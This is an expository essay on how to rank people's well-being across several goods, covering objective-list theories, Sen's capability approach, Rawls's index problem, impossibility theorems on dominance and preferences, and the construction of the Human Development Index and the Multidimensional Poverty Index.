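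Making the floor vague may not remove the jump. On the supervaluation account of vagueness, it would still be true that there is a jump, though not true of any particular point that the jump is there. To avoid the jump, the floor would have to fade in gradually, with pleasure mattering more as it becomes scarce, which would make the rule a form of diminishing benefit.

Pummer presents these difficulties as an argument for hedonism, since hedonists can set a ceiling on the value of painful lives without jumps or caps. But Pummer notes that similar arguments might start from the claim that enough irrationality or frustrated desire limits how good a life can be. Those arguments would favour theories on which rationality or the satisfaction of desires is the only good. The arguments cannot all succeed, so hedonists need some independent reason to think that pain is special.

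Some pluralists judge case by case, without a general rule. Hedden and Muñoz mention W. D. Ross and Jonathan Dancy as sceptics about any principles for resolving moral conflicts. Someone who takes this approach to well-being can avoid every counterexample above, because they never have to accept a result that seems wrong. But their mistakes are harder to detect. If they rank Greta above Hugo today and Hugo above Greta tomorrow, they have no formula for checking which judgement was wrong.

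Hedden and Muñoz propose Dimensionalism, the principle that how two things compare overall depends only on how they compare in each relevant dimension. Suppose a second pair of people match Greta and Hugo respectively in knowledge, friendship and pleasure. A judge who ranks the second pair the other way round must name a further good in which the pairs differ. Hedden and Muñoz recommend the principle as a working hypothesis and have no decisive argument for it. Together with dominance, it can expose inconsistent judgements, but it does not determine whether Greta or Hugo is better off.

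### What the scores have to mean

The rules use different information, so the same scores may be good enough for one and meaningless for another.

| Rule | Greta | Hugo | What the scores must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 19 | 18 | how much of one good is worth how much of another |
| Knowledge first | 9 | 6 | who has more knowledge |
| Sum of square roots | 7 | 7.35 | the same as for the total, and a true zero for each good |
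| Strongest good | 9 | 6 | whether a level of one good is higher than a level of another |
| Weakest good | 1 | 6 | whether a level of one good is lower than a level of another |

Suppose a researcher scores pleasure out of 100 instead of 10. Greta's pleasure score becomes 10 and Hugo's becomes 60. Hugo now has the higher total, by 72 to 28, and Greta's weakest good scores higher than Hugo's, by 9 to 6. The new scale reverses both rankings, although neither life has changed.

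The researcher can restore the original rankings by dividing the pleasure scores by ten. But this assumes that the original scores were comparable, so that a point of pleasure was worth a point of friendship. Hurka makes a similar point about weights. If one unit of knowledge is worth two of friendship, knowledge seems to be the greater good. But if we measure knowledge in units a quarter of the size, one unit is worth only half a unit of friendship. Hurka concludes that we can't strictly call either of two such goods greater. We can still informally call one greater if people should usually choose it when the two conflict.

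Greta's lead of 19 to 18 therefore means nothing until someone judges how much friendship makes up for a loss of pleasure. People can judge this by comparing imaginary lives, much as Hooker does to test items for the list. They could ask, for example, whether Greta would be better off if she saw her friends less and enjoyed herself more. Their answers will usually be rough. If any weight on pleasure from 0.2 to 0.5 is defensible, Greta leads at some of these weights and Hugo at others, so her lead at equal weights does not show that she is better off.

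### Is the list arbitrary?

Critics complain that nothing explains why these items are on the list and others are not. Fletcher replies that every theory of well-being faces this complaint, because explanations have to stop somewhere. Hedonists cannot easily explain why pleasure is good for people, nor can desire theorists easily say why getting what one wants is good. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, likewise finds no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with a single good.

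Perfectionists explain the list by holding that all its goods develop human nature, for example by exercising rationality. Heathwood points out that such a theory is not really pluralist, because one feature makes every item good. Hurka objects that a person who carries out a complex plan to hurt others may exercise as much rationality as someone who helps them, so rationality does not explain why virtue is good. Perfectionism also has trouble explaining why pain is bad, since a person in pain may still be developing their human nature.

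Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, argues directly that there must be more than one basic good. Lin observes that a pleasure makes a person better off in one respect at exactly the times when they feel it. This requires a good that can benefit people only at those times, and Lin argues that there must also be at least one other basic good. If Lin is right, a list with several items may be correct even if nobody can explain what unites them.

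Fletcher's reply defends the list better than it defends any way of weighting the goods on it. Hedonists may be no better at explaining why pleasure is good than pluralists are at explaining why their goods are, but hedonists do not have to say how much friendship pleasure is worth. Pluralists have the additional burden of weighting their goods, and the most they can say is that a theory with one good avoids this by leaving out things that matter.

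### A hidden common value

Another objection is that nobody could rank Greta and Hugo unless knowledge, friendship and pleasure were all good because they provide the same thing. Heathwood discusses a related worry about "radical" pluralists, who think that goods such as friendship and achievement each add their own kind of value to a life. If all these goods make lives better, they may still share a common measure, well-being.

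The objection confuses a common value with a common measure. A pluralist can agree that every item on the list contributes to well-being without treating well-being as a further item, or as the feature that makes the others good. Hooker gives the example of someone who can pay for a niece's week at the beach or for a week off work in which a nephew could finish a musical score. The giver should compare how much each would benefit, which depends on how much pleasure and achievement each already has. The giver is comparing gains in well-being, but those gains consist in pleasure and achievement.

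If the giver could state exactly how large each benefit was, the benefits would share a common scale. A pluralist who uses a weighted sum accepts such a scale but can still hold that the goods differ in kind. Hedden and Muñoz suggest that regret is a sign of this difference. A person who takes an exciting job far from their friends may have something to regret even if the choice was right, because the job does not replace what they have lost.

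Values can be compared without a common scale, however, as the example of the society with much more liberty and trivially less equality shows. Chang also mentions imprecise units, which would let someone say roughly how much better one life is than another. The objection therefore fails against pluralists who claim only to rank some lives. It is stronger against anyone who publishes exact totals, since they must explain what their points measure.

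### People who reject the weights

Suppose Greta cares little for pleasure and thinks her life is going wonderfully. An evaluator who ranks her below Hugo seems to be imposing a standard she rejects. Fletcher answers that a list specifies only what is good for people, so it does not imply that anyone may force those goods on Greta. This addresses the worry about interference, but she can still object that the ranking is wrong about her life.

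Fletcher designed his list to meet part of this complaint. Peter Railton argued that a person's good cannot be something they are entirely indifferent to. Every item on Fletcher's list involves a favourable attitude, since friends feel affection for each other and people achieve only what they were aiming at, so nobody could have all these goods and be indifferent to everything in their life. But Greta may value both friendship and pleasure and still reject the evaluator's weights, and the design of the list does not address that objection.

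Frugé, in *Aggregating Personal Value*, proposes that how goods combine depends on what the person values. For example, someone who had an unhappy childhood may care especially that their life keeps getting better, while someone else may care only about the total. Frugé argues mainly from the view that things are good for people because they value them, which objective-list theorists reject. But a theorist could hold that the list is the same for everyone and only the rule for combining goods varies. Frugé calls one such view "wacky" but not incoherent.

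On such a view, Greta's rule determines how well her life goes, and Hugo's determines how well his does. If Greta cares about excelling at something and Hugo about balance, each may do better than the other by their own standard. That respects what they value, but an evaluator who has to decide which of them is worse off has no rule that both accept.

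## Capabilities, dominance and people's own values

When two people, like Greta and Hugo, accept no common rule for combining goods, an evaluator could make only the comparisons that every reasonable rule supports. Amartya Sen does this in the capability approach, which compares people by what they are able to do and be. He began developing it in 1979 as an alternative to comparing people by their resources or their happiness. It has shaped indices such as the Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index.

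### What people can do and be

Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, compares two poor people. One has a higher income and eats more food, but also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, and so is weaker and more undernourished. Sen thinks it is obvious that the richer person does not have the higher standard of living, because what matters is how well nourished a person is, and food is only a means to that.

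Sen uses the word "functionings" for the things a person is or does, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. A capability is a person's real opportunity to achieve a functioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* (2011) gives the example of a woman who has the right to vote but lives 200 kilometres from the nearest polling station and has no transport. She lacks the capability to vote. Someone who lives next to the polling station but stays at home has the capability but not the functioning. Similarly, a person who fasts may be as undernourished as a person who starves, but the one who fasts could eat.

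Conversion factors determine how much functioning a person gets out of a resource. They can be personal, social or environmental. For example, how much a bicycle helps someone get around depends on whether they can ride it, whether their society lets women cycle and whether there are decent roads. Adam Smith noticed that the clothes people need to appear in public without shame vary with their society's customs.

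A full comparison of people's opportunities also has to include every combination open to each person. A poor single parent may be able to take a job that feeds the family, or stay at home and look after the children, but not both. Someone who checked each opportunity separately would count both and overestimate the parent's freedom. Researchers can rarely observe all the combinations, so they usually measure functionings instead.

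Sen objects to judging how well off people are by asking how satisfied they are, because people who have little hope learn to want little. Someone who is poor, ill and overworked may be content because of religion or propaganda, but is not doing well. Sen accepts that happiness is one valuable functioning among others. He also distinguishes what people desire or enjoy from what they value on reflection, because someone can learn to be happy without a thing and still value it. People's reflective values might therefore deserve a role in the ranking.

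### Ranking without exact weights

Sen separates the question of which things are valuable from the question of how valuable each one is. Knowing which things are valuable is enough to rank by dominance, provided that more of each is always better. This condition can fail, as with calories, which are good for someone up to a point and bad beyond it. Sen expects such cases to involve mostly means, so an evaluator can often avoid them by looking at the end instead, in this case being well nourished.

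To fill some of the gaps that dominance leaves, Sen again uses a range of weights. His "intersection approach" keeps every comparison on which all reasonable weights agree. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* describes four people who disagree about how much a unit of literacy is worth compared with a unit of health. Their answers are a half, a third, a quarter and a fifth. They might have to rank three people with these scores:

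| | Literacy | Health | Total at ½ | Total at ⅓ | Total at ¼ | Total at ⅕ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 2.25 | 2.2 |
| Jonas | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| Kemal | 5 | 1 | 3.5 | 2.67 | 2.25 | 2 |

Kemal dominates Jonas. Neither Ines nor Jonas dominates the other, but all four judges put Ines ahead, so the intersection approach ranks her above him. It leaves Ines and Kemal unranked because two judges favour Kemal, one ranks them equal and one favours Ines. The judges need to check only the highest and lowest weights. If Ines is ahead of Jonas at weights of both a half and a fifth, she is ahead at every weight in between, because the gap between their weighted sums changes at a constant rate as the weight changes.

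The result depends on who counts as a reasonable judge. Without the judge who chose a fifth, two judges would put Kemal ahead of Ines and none would put her ahead of him. One unusual opinion can therefore prevent a ranking, and an evaluator who admits every possible weight is left with little more than dominance. Sen leaves the choice of capabilities and weights to public reasoning and democratic decision. He expects people to agree most easily about basic capabilities, such as adequate nutrition, shelter and schooling.

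Sen wants the ranking to reflect the lives that people "have reason to value", but this phrase is ambiguous. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Khader and Kosko (2019) find three meanings in it: what a person has actually reasoned to be valuable, what they would value after proper reflection or public debate, and what is valuable whether or not they value it. Under the last meaning, a person's own weights have no special authority, even over their own life. Under either of the others, two people may have reason to weigh health and learning differently.

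### Thresholds and scarce budgets

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoids weights in another way. She lists ten central capabilities, including bodily health, practical reason, affiliation and play, and argues that human dignity entitles everyone to a minimum level of each. She denies that a surplus of one can make up for a shortfall in another. For example, a champion athlete who cannot read would still have a claim to an education, regardless of fame or extra income. Robeyns (2016), in *Capabilitarianism*, quotes her view that no single numerical scale can represent capabilities "without distortion".

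The usual objection is that governments cannot afford to meet every threshold at once. Nussbaum sets her thresholds so high that no country meets them all, although she has suggested that Finland may be close. Suppose a district can afford either a clinic that would bring 300 people up to the health threshold or a school that would bring 500 up to the education threshold. Whichever it builds, some people will remain below a threshold. The political philosopher Thomas Pogge asked in 2002 how capabilities should be weighed against each other and how governments should pay for them.

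Nussbaum's view can be defended against this objection if it concerns what people are owed, not which project to fund first. If the district builds the school, the people who needed the clinic still have a claim to health care, even if they can use the school. An ordinary weighted sum leaves out this claim, because any loss counts as fully made up once the total is high enough.

But the thresholds do not give the district a reason to choose one building over the other. If it would build the school for 500 pupils but would build the clinic if the school could take only 310, it has roughly decided how many shortfalls in education matter as much as 300 in health. It could argue that health comes first because other capabilities are worth little to someone who is gravely ill, but this is also a judgement about relative importance. The thresholds also do not show which of two people is worse off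 when one falls short in health and the other in education.

### Rawls's index and Arrow's complaint

The political philosopher John Rawls faced a similar problem with resources. In his theory of justice, people's shares consist of primary goods, things that every rational person presumably wants, such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. His difference principle gives priority to the worst-off group. To identify that group, Rawls needed an index, a rule that ranks people by their whole bundle of goods.

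*Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey 2006) quotes a long passage in which Rawls tries to make the problem smaller. In his theory, everyone has the same basic liberties, so the index does not have to balance liberties against income. The more favoured groups often have more of every unequally distributed good, so they are clearly better off. The index then needs weights only for the least advantaged, and Rawls would set those weights by asking which combination of goods a representative member of that group would rationally prefer.

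The economist Kenneth Arrow, whose theorem about voting also applies with values in place of voters, complained in 1973 that weighing several primary goods against each other is "in principle as difficult as the problem of interpersonal comparability". Rawls had turned to goods partly to avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's, so if Arrow was right, having to weight the goods left Rawls with a problem just as hard.

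Richard Arneson turned the complaint into a dilemma in 1990. If Rawls uses the same weights for everybody, he judges some people's lives by values they do not share. If he uses each person's own weights, he seems to be comparing people's welfare after all. Rawls denied that the index should measure anything psychological and called its construction "a moral and practical problem". This explains what the weights are for, but not what they should be.

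In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen accused Rawls of "fetishism" for treating goods as advantages in themselves, when an advantage is a relation between goods and a person. A disabled person with an average bundle of goods would get nothing extra under the difference principle, even if the disability made those goods far less useful to them. Rawls worried that hard cases like this could distract people's moral judgement. Sen replied that the problem is not limited to hard cases, because people commonly differ in health, climate, working conditions and body size.

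Replacing goods with functionings answers Sen's objection but not Arrow's, because health and learning must be weighted against each other just as income and opportunities must. Sen and Rawls both rely on dominance to reduce the need for weights. Sen wrote in 1992 that having more of every relevant functioning is clearly an improvement, whatever the weights. This claim conflicts with another that looks just as safe.

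### A ranking that goes in a circle

Suppose that Ana and Ben both value health and learning but weigh them differently. If *h* is a person's health score and *l* their learning score, Ana values a life at 4*h* + *l*, and Ben values one at *h* + 4*l*. These are their considered values, not passing desires. An evaluator wants to respect two principles:

- **Dominance:** a person who has more health and more learning than another is better off.
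- **Respect for a person's own ranking:** if someone ranks one combination above another for their own life, they are better off with the first.

Each pair of scores below gives health first and learning second.

1. Ana with (2, 9) is better off than Ben with (1, 8), because she has more of both.
2. Ben with (1, 8) is better off than Ben with (9, 2), because he values the first at 1 + 32 = 33 and the second at 9 + 8 = 17.
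3. Ben with (9, 2) is better off than Ana with (8, 1), because he has more of both.
4. Ana with (8, 1) is better off than Ana with (2, 9), because she values the first at 32 + 1 = 33 and the second at 8 + 9 = 17.

The four steps start and end with Ana at (2, 9). If "better off" is transitive, she is better off than herself, which is impossible. The proof does not compare Ana's 33 with Ben's 33 or 17, since the numbers only record the order in which each person ranks their own possible lives. A partial ranking, which may leave some pairs unranked, does not avoid the contradiction, because the two principles require all four of these comparisons.

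Smaller disagreements have the same result. Suppose Ana gives health a weight of 1.1 and learning a weight of 1, and Ben does the reverse. Ana still prefers (8, 2) to (2.1, 8.1), by 10.8 to 10.41, and Ben still prefers (2, 8) to (8.1, 2.1) by the same margin. Dominance ranks Ben with (8.1, 2.1) above Ana with (8, 2), and Ana with (2.1, 8.1) above Ben with (2, 8). These rankings again form a circle, although one person's lead over the other is now only a tenth of a point in both health and learning.

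The intersection approach avoids the circle if it applies every acceptable set of weights to everybody's life. Ana's weights and Ben's weights both put (9, 2) above (8, 1), so Ben with (9, 2) is better off than Ana with (8, 1). But they disagree about (8, 1) and (2, 9), so the approach leaves these two unranked, even when both are possible lives for Ana and she clearly prefers one of them.

### What the theorems assume

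Economists and philosophers have proved several versions of this conflict. The early ones are about ranking whole distributions. Fleurbaey credits them to Gibbard (1979), who was writing about Rawls's difference principle, to his own 2003 paper with Alain Trannoy, and to Brun and Tungodden (2004), who asked whether the intersection approach could solve the index problem. They share what he describes as a transfer principle. If one person has more of every good than another, a transfer from the first to the second improves the distribution, as long as the first still has more of every good. They also assume the Pareto principle, which here means that one distribution is better than another if everybody prefers their own share in it.

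We can also use Ana and Ben to show how these two principles conflict, if we treat health and learning as things one person could transfer to another. The number after each pair of scores is the value the person puts on that pair.

| Distribution | Ana | Ben | Why it is better than the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 9): 17 | (1, 8): 33 | |
| Second | (1.6, 8.9): 15.3 | (1.4, 8.1): 33.8 | Ana, who has more of both, gives some to Ben |
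| Third | (3.5, 2): 16 | (10, 6): 34 | both prefer their new share |
| Fourth | (3.6, 2.5): 16.9 | (9.9, 5.5): 31.9 | Ben, who has more of both, gives some to Ana |

Each distribution is better than the one before it, but Ana and Ben both prefer the first to the fourth. The Pareto principle therefore implies that the first is better than the fourth, which makes the ranking circular again.

Fleurbaey points out that the transfer principle includes a preference for equality as well as the idea of dominance. Someone who does not care about inequality could reject it and escape the conflict. His own theorem removes this escape, because it ranks individual situations instead of distributions. A situation consists of what a person has and how that person ranks what they might have. Fleurbaey assumes dominance only where one person is ahead in every dimension. He also assumes that people are better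 off with whatever they prefer, that they always prefer more to less and that their preferences have no sudden jumps. (His model also assumes that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes, which Ana's and Ben's weighted sums satisfy.)

Fleurbaey proves that both principles can hold over a range of possible achievements only if people rank everything in that range in the same way. Sen and Rawls had hoped that a large overlap between people's rankings would make an index easier to construct, but even a large overlap is not enough for dominance between people who keep their own rankings.

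Pattanaik and Xu (2008), in *On Dominance and Context-dependence in Multi-attribute Decisions*, assume only that there is at least one reversal, which is much weaker than requiring respect for everything a person prefers. For example, (9, 2) might be better than (2, 9) for Ana and worse for Ben, which could be because of their own values or the customs of the societies they live in. They also assume continuity, which implies that if one situation is better than another, it is still better after a small enough loss. Ana with slightly less than (9, 2) is then still better off than Ana with (2, 9), and Ben with slightly less than (2, 9) is still better off than Ben with (9, 2). The other two steps follow from dominance and complete a circle like the one above, where the loss was one point in each dimension.

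Their proof also works with a weaker form of dominance, on which a person who is ahead is at least as well off as the other, but the ranking must then be transitive. With the usual form, the ranking only needs to contain no circles. The same reasoning applies to choices unrelated to welfare. In an example from Hare (2007), a buyer always prefers a car that is better in both comfort and style. When the two conflict, the buyer gives more weight to comfort when choosing between Mercedes and to style when choosing between Bentleys. These preferences can also form a circle.

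Another of Pattanaik and Xu's results does not require the ranking to be consistent. Suppose that Ana and Ben both have 6 for health and 6 for learning, but Ana is better off because of her values. By continuity, she would still be better off if her health fell very slightly. But Ben would then have more health than Ana and the same learning, so by dominance he would be at least as well off as she is, which is a contradiction. Someone who accepts dominance and continuity must therefore hold that people with the same achievements are equally well off, whatever they value.

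Fleurbaey extends the proof to sets of options. This addresses an objection Sen could make, that these theorems concern achievements, whereas he cares most about opportunities. It seems more plausible that people with better options in every dimension are better off, because they can choose according to their own values. But if each person can have one of the combinations in the circle or anything with less of both health and learning, each would choose the best combination available, and the same four steps follow. Fleurbaey adds that people's values should also influence which options they get. If all of Ben's options are rich in health and poor in learning, a few more options of the same kind do not give him what he cares about.

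### Three ways to construct an index

Fleurbaey traces the problem to three requirements that an index cannot meet together: it should respect each person's own ranking, use only the order of people's preferences without comparing how satisfied different people are, and ignore what people think of alternatives they do not have. Dropping the first requirement lets an evaluator ignore personal preferences, dropping the second allows comparisons of utility, and dropping the third allows each person's situation to be compared with a reference bundle.

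An evaluator who ignores personal preferences ranks people only by what they have. With equal weights on health and learning, Ben with (9, 2) scores 5.5 and Ana with (8, 1) scores 4.5. Such an index always satisfies dominance. Fleurbaey calls it "perfectionist", though it may use Rawls's primary goods instead of an ideal of the good life. Rawls would defend it by saying that people are responsible for their own ends, so someone with expensive tastes has no claim to a larger share. Sen quotes another defence from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who argues that the standards of well-being people use in moral judgements are objective, in that they do not depend on the tastes of the person concerned.

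This approach suits a government deciding who needs medical care, since caring more about books does not remove a patient's need. It is less convincing as an account of how well Ana's life is going. She can complain that an index with equal weights ranks (2, 9) above (8, 1) for her, even though moving from (8, 1) to (2, 9) would mean giving up most of what matters to her.

Sen considers Scanlon's view too pure and thinks tastes can count alongside objective facts. He could keep dominance and still give tastes some influence by adding a functioning, such as living by one's own values. If Ana, with (8, 1), does better on this functioning than Ben, with (9, 2), he no longer dominates her, and the circle breaks at the third step. But the evaluator must then judge whether Ana's life fits her values better than Ben's life fits his. That is close to the comparison Arrow thought Rawls could not avoid.

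A welfarist accepts such comparisons and ranks people by utility, which may measure happiness or the satisfaction of preferences. If Ana's 33 and Ben's 17 were on a common scale, Ana would be better off with (8, 1) than Ben is with (9, 2), although he has more of both. The economist John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism, the best-known welfarist theory, as the only way to avoid discriminating unfairly between people's equally urgent needs. Welfarism also respects how people rank their own possible lives.

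But preferences do not provide the common scale. Doubling all of Ben's numbers would not change his preferences, but it would raise his 17 to 34 and put him ahead of Ana. Harsanyi and others compared people by asking whether someone would rather be one person or another. Sen doubts that answers about such imaginary choices have a clear meaning. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm looked for "fundamental preferences", which rank personal characteristics together with goods. Rawls rejected a shared ranking of this kind because he thought citizens' conceptions of the good are incommensurable. Comparing satisfaction could also hide the deprivation that the capability approach aims to reveal, as in the case of Sen's contented but deprived person.

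The reference-bundle approach, which Fleurbaey defends, respects each person's ranking without using a common scale of satisfaction. It derives from work by the economists Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler in 1978. The evaluator chooses a reference bundle, such as (1, 1), and a person's score is the multiple of it that they consider exactly as good as what they have. Ana has (8, 1), which she values at 33. She values (*k*, *k*) at 4*k* + *k* = 5*k*, so her score is 33/5, or 6.6. Ben also values (*k*, *k*) at 5*k*, and he values his bundle of (9, 2) at 17, so his score is 17/5, or 3.4.

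| | Health | Learning | Equally good in their own view | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 8 | 1 | (6.6, 6.6) | 6.6 |
| Ben | 1 | 8 | (6.6, 6.6) | 6.6 |
| Ana | 2 | 9 | (3.4, 3.4) | 3.4 |
| Ben | 9 | 2 | (3.4, 3.4) | 3.4 |

Doubling Ben's numbers would not affect his score, because it would also double the value he puts on the reference bundle. The scores also respect each person's own ranking, but they violate dominance in two cases. Ana with (8, 1) ranks above Ben with (9, 2), and Ben with (1, 8) ranks above Ana with (2, 9). Fleurbaey thinks this is reasonable because the person who has more may have a mix that suits them very badly. Ben would gladly exchange (9, 2) for (1, 8), which Ana would consider much worse than her own (8, 1).

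Fairness gives a reason to care about bundles that people do not have. Suppose the reference bundle is an equal share of all available resources. If Ben prefers an equal share to what he has, and Ana prefers what she has, then Ben has a complaint and Ana does not. This argument is strong for goods that a society distributes, such as income, but weaker for health and learning, which nobody can divide into equal shares in the same way.

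The choice of reference bundle can also change who ranks as better off. With multiples of (4, 1), Ana's (8, 1) scores 33/17, or about 1.9, and Ben's (9, 2) scores 17/8, or about 2.1, so Ben is now ahead. The evaluator doesn't have to choose weights for Ana and Ben but does have to choose a reference bundle, which can matter just as much. An equal share of the available goods is a less arbitrary choice than most, but it is possible only when there are goods to divide.

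Sen's worry about people who adapt to deprivation also remains. The method ignores how contented people are, so a cheerful temperament does not raise anyone's score, but adapted values can. Suppose Ana gives learning little weight only because no school would admit her. If she gave learning and health the same weight, (8, 1) would be as good for her as (4.5, 4.5), and her score would be 4.5 instead of 6.6. By accepting her present values, the evaluator may understate the harm of her exclusion from school. Applying the method only to values that people would keep after reflection would help, but someone would have to judge which values those are.

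Fleurbaey's compromise is to apply dominance only within a set of bundles where, of any two, one has at least as much of every good as the other, such as the multiples of (1, 1). A person with (5, 5) then ranks above a person with (4, 4), whatever their values. He proves that an index that has no sudden jumps, respects preferences and satisfies dominance within such a set must use information about bundles other than the ones people actually have, as the reference-bundle method does.

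A large lead in everything also avoids the conflict between dominance and people's own values, if those values do not differ too much. Suppose that both scales run from 0 to 10 and that everyone has either Ana's weights or Ben's. With multiples of (1, 1) as the reference, a person who leads another by at least four points in both health and learning always gets the higher score. We can therefore often use dominance to compare a very deprived person with a very fortunate one without overriding anybody's values. The conflict arises when one person is only slightly ahead in everything, as Ben with (9, 2) is ahead of Ana with (8, 1).

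## The Human Development Index and the Multidimensional Poverty Index

Every year the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) combines each country's health, schooling and income into one number, the Human Development Index (HDI). The HDI applies the same weights to everyone, whatever they value themselves. This avoids the conflict between dominance and people's own rankings, but UNDP has to choose the weights, and its formula implies a dollar price for a year of life.

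### How UNDP calculates the index

UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* (2025) set a minimum and a maximum for four indicators:

| | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Schooling that children can expect | 0 years | 18 years |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years |
| National income per head | $100 | $75,000 |

A country's score on an indicator is how far it has come from the minimum to the maximum, as a fraction between 0 and 1. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores. For income, UNDP first takes logarithms, because it assumes that each further dollar does less to expand what people can do. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three scores:

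*HDI = (health × education × income)*<sup>1/3</sup>

In 2023, Benin had a life expectancy of 60.8 years, which gives a health score of 40.8/65, or 0.628. Its education score was 0.396, and its income of $3,806 per head gives an income score of 0.550. Its Human Development Index is the cube root of the product of these three scores, 0.515.

Until 2010, UNDP added the three scores and divided by three, which would give Benin 0.525. It switched to the geometric mean so that a high score in one dimension would no longer fully make up for a low score in another. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 have the same arithmetic mean as three scores of 0.7, but their geometric mean is only 0.62. The new formula is a balancing rule, like those that some objective-list theorists favour. UNDP kept the arithmetic mean for combining the two kinds of schooling. Many developing countries have adults with little education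 but are trying to enrol every child, and UNDP thinks that progress with children should fully offset the adults' low score.

According to UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026), the global HDI rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. Apart from the pandemic years, this was the slowest progress since the index began. Iceland came first with 0.975, followed by Norway with 0.973 and Switzerland with 0.971, as Daily Baltic's *Estonia holds 37th place in UN human development ranking* (2026) reports. (The bounds may have changed slightly since 2025. Estonia's published figures give 0.901 under the bounds above, but its official score is 0.904.)

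A very small change in score can move a country into a different category. India's score rose from 0.699 to 0.700, which moved it from "medium" to "high" human development, although Makhana Mornings' *India's Human Development Index hits 0.700, rank unchanged* (2026) notes that it stayed in 127th place. A country with a score of 0.7 and a life expectancy of 72 would gain 0.001 if its life expectancy rose by less than three months.

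### The price of a year of life

Under a geometric mean with equal weights, a one per cent rise in any of the three scores has the same effect on the HDI. This makes it possible to work out how much income counts for as much as a year of life. Let *L* be life expectancy and *Y* income per head. One more year raises the health score by a fraction 1/(*L* − 20) of itself. One more dollar raises the income score by a fraction 1/(*Y* ln(*Y*/100)). Dividing the first by the second gives the value of a year in dollars of income per head:

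*Y* ln(*Y*/100) / (*L* − 20)

The two maximums and the education score cancel out, but the minimums for income and life expectancy remain. The table compares this value with the one an arithmetic mean would give with the same bounds, which is always about 10.2 per cent of income.

| | Income per head | Life expectancy | Value of a year | Share of income | Value under an arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
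| A very poor country | $1,000 | 60 | $58 | 5.8% | $102 |
| Benin, 2023 | $3,806 | 60.8 | $340 | 8.9% | $388 |
| A rich country | $50,000 | 82 | $5,010 | 10.0% | $5,090 |

These rates apply to small changes. The curve matters a little for larger ones. A full extra year would offset a fall in income of about $55 in the very poor country and $4,700 in the rich one.

In *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012), the economist Martin Ravallion calculated these values with the bounds UNDP used in 2010. He found that the value of a year of life in the index ranged from about 50 cents in Zimbabwe to almost $9,000 in the richest countries. Zimbabwe's figure was so low because its income was barely above the minimum, where the logarithm is close to zero. Ravallion objected that a poor country's HDI could keep rising with a little economic growth even if its health system collapsed.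 In the very poor country above, income growth of about 6 per cent would offset the loss of a year of life expectancy.

He also thought that the index valued schooling far too highly compared with what it adds to people's earnings. In Benin, one more year of average adult schooling raises the index by the same amount as an extra $1,170 of income per head, nearly a third of the country's average income, or an extra 3.4 years of life expectancy.

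Jeni Klugman, who directed the 2010 report, and her colleagues defended the formula in 2011. One reply to Ravallion is that the HDI is meant to measure capabilities, so its trade-offs are not prices that anyone puts on human lives. Another is that a dollar helps a person living on $1,000 a year much more than one living on $50,000. This explains most of the gap between $58 and $5,010, since any index that takes the logarithm of income will show a large gap in dollars.

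A year of life is worth 5.8 per cent of income in the very poor country and 10 per cent in the rich one because the geometric mean gives more credit for improving whichever score is lower. The very poor country scores 0.35 for income and 0.62 for health, so extra income counts for more and extra life for less. Anyone who wants the index to reward balance has to accept some effect of this kind, but its size depends on where UNDP sets the minimums. If the minimum life expectancy were 30 instead of 20, a year in the very poor country would be worth $77 instead of $58. UNDP chose 20 because no country had a lower life expectancy in the twentieth century. That is a reasonable way to set the bottom of a scale, but it does not justify valuing a year of life at $58.

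The maximums matter too, because gains beyond them add nothing to a country's score. Nine countries had incomes above the maximum of $75,000 per head in 2023. For these countries, even a tiny gain in schooling counts for more in the index than any amount of extra income.

### Counting what a household lacks

The HDI uses national averages, so it cannot show how health, schooling and income are distributed within a country. UNDP also publishes a version that lowers each country's score to account for inequality, which reduced Nepal's from 0.622 to 0.437 in 2023. But even this version does not show whether the people with the worst health also have the least schooling. Researchers can find that out only if the same survey collects all the information about each person, and many countries have no such survey for the HDI's indicators.

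The global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI) starts from household surveys instead. UNDP publishes it with the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative, using a method that the economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster developed. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) gives the indicators and weights. The three dimensions have equal weights, which the indicators in each dimension share equally:

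| Dimension | Indicators | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Health | nutrition, child mortality | 1/6 |
| Education | years of schooling, school attendance | 1/6 |
| Standard of living | cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing, assets | 1/18 |

Each indicator has a cutoff. A household is deprived in nutrition if anyone under 70 is undernourished. It is deprived in years of schooling only if no one old enough to have completed six years of school has done so. Researchers add up the weights of the indicators in which a household is deprived, and they count all its members as poor if the total is at least one third.

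Suppose Rosa's family has an undernourished child, cooks with wood, shares a toilet with the neighbours and has no electricity. Its score is 1/6 + 3/18, which is exactly the poverty cutoff of one third, so everyone in the family counts as poor. If the family gets electricity, its score falls to 5/18, or about 0.28, and no one in it counts as poor, though the child is still undernourished.

The MPI is the share of people who are poor multiplied by the intensity of their poverty, which is their average score. If 40 of a village's 100 people are poor and their average score is 0.5, the village's MPI is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. If those 40 people lose access to more things and their average rises to 0.6, the MPI rises to 0.24, but a simple count of the poor would still be 40.

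In the 2026 update, 1.2 billion of the 6.3 billion people in 108 countries, or 18.9 per cent, were poor by this measure. More than half of them, 617 million, were children. Sub-Saharan Africa had 616 million poor people, just over half its population. The global total was 51.5 million higher than in the previous update, according to UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026). The update uses new surveys from 13 countries, so some of the increase may have happened over several years. But of the 89 countries with data on trends, 33 had halved their MPI in fewer than 15 years.

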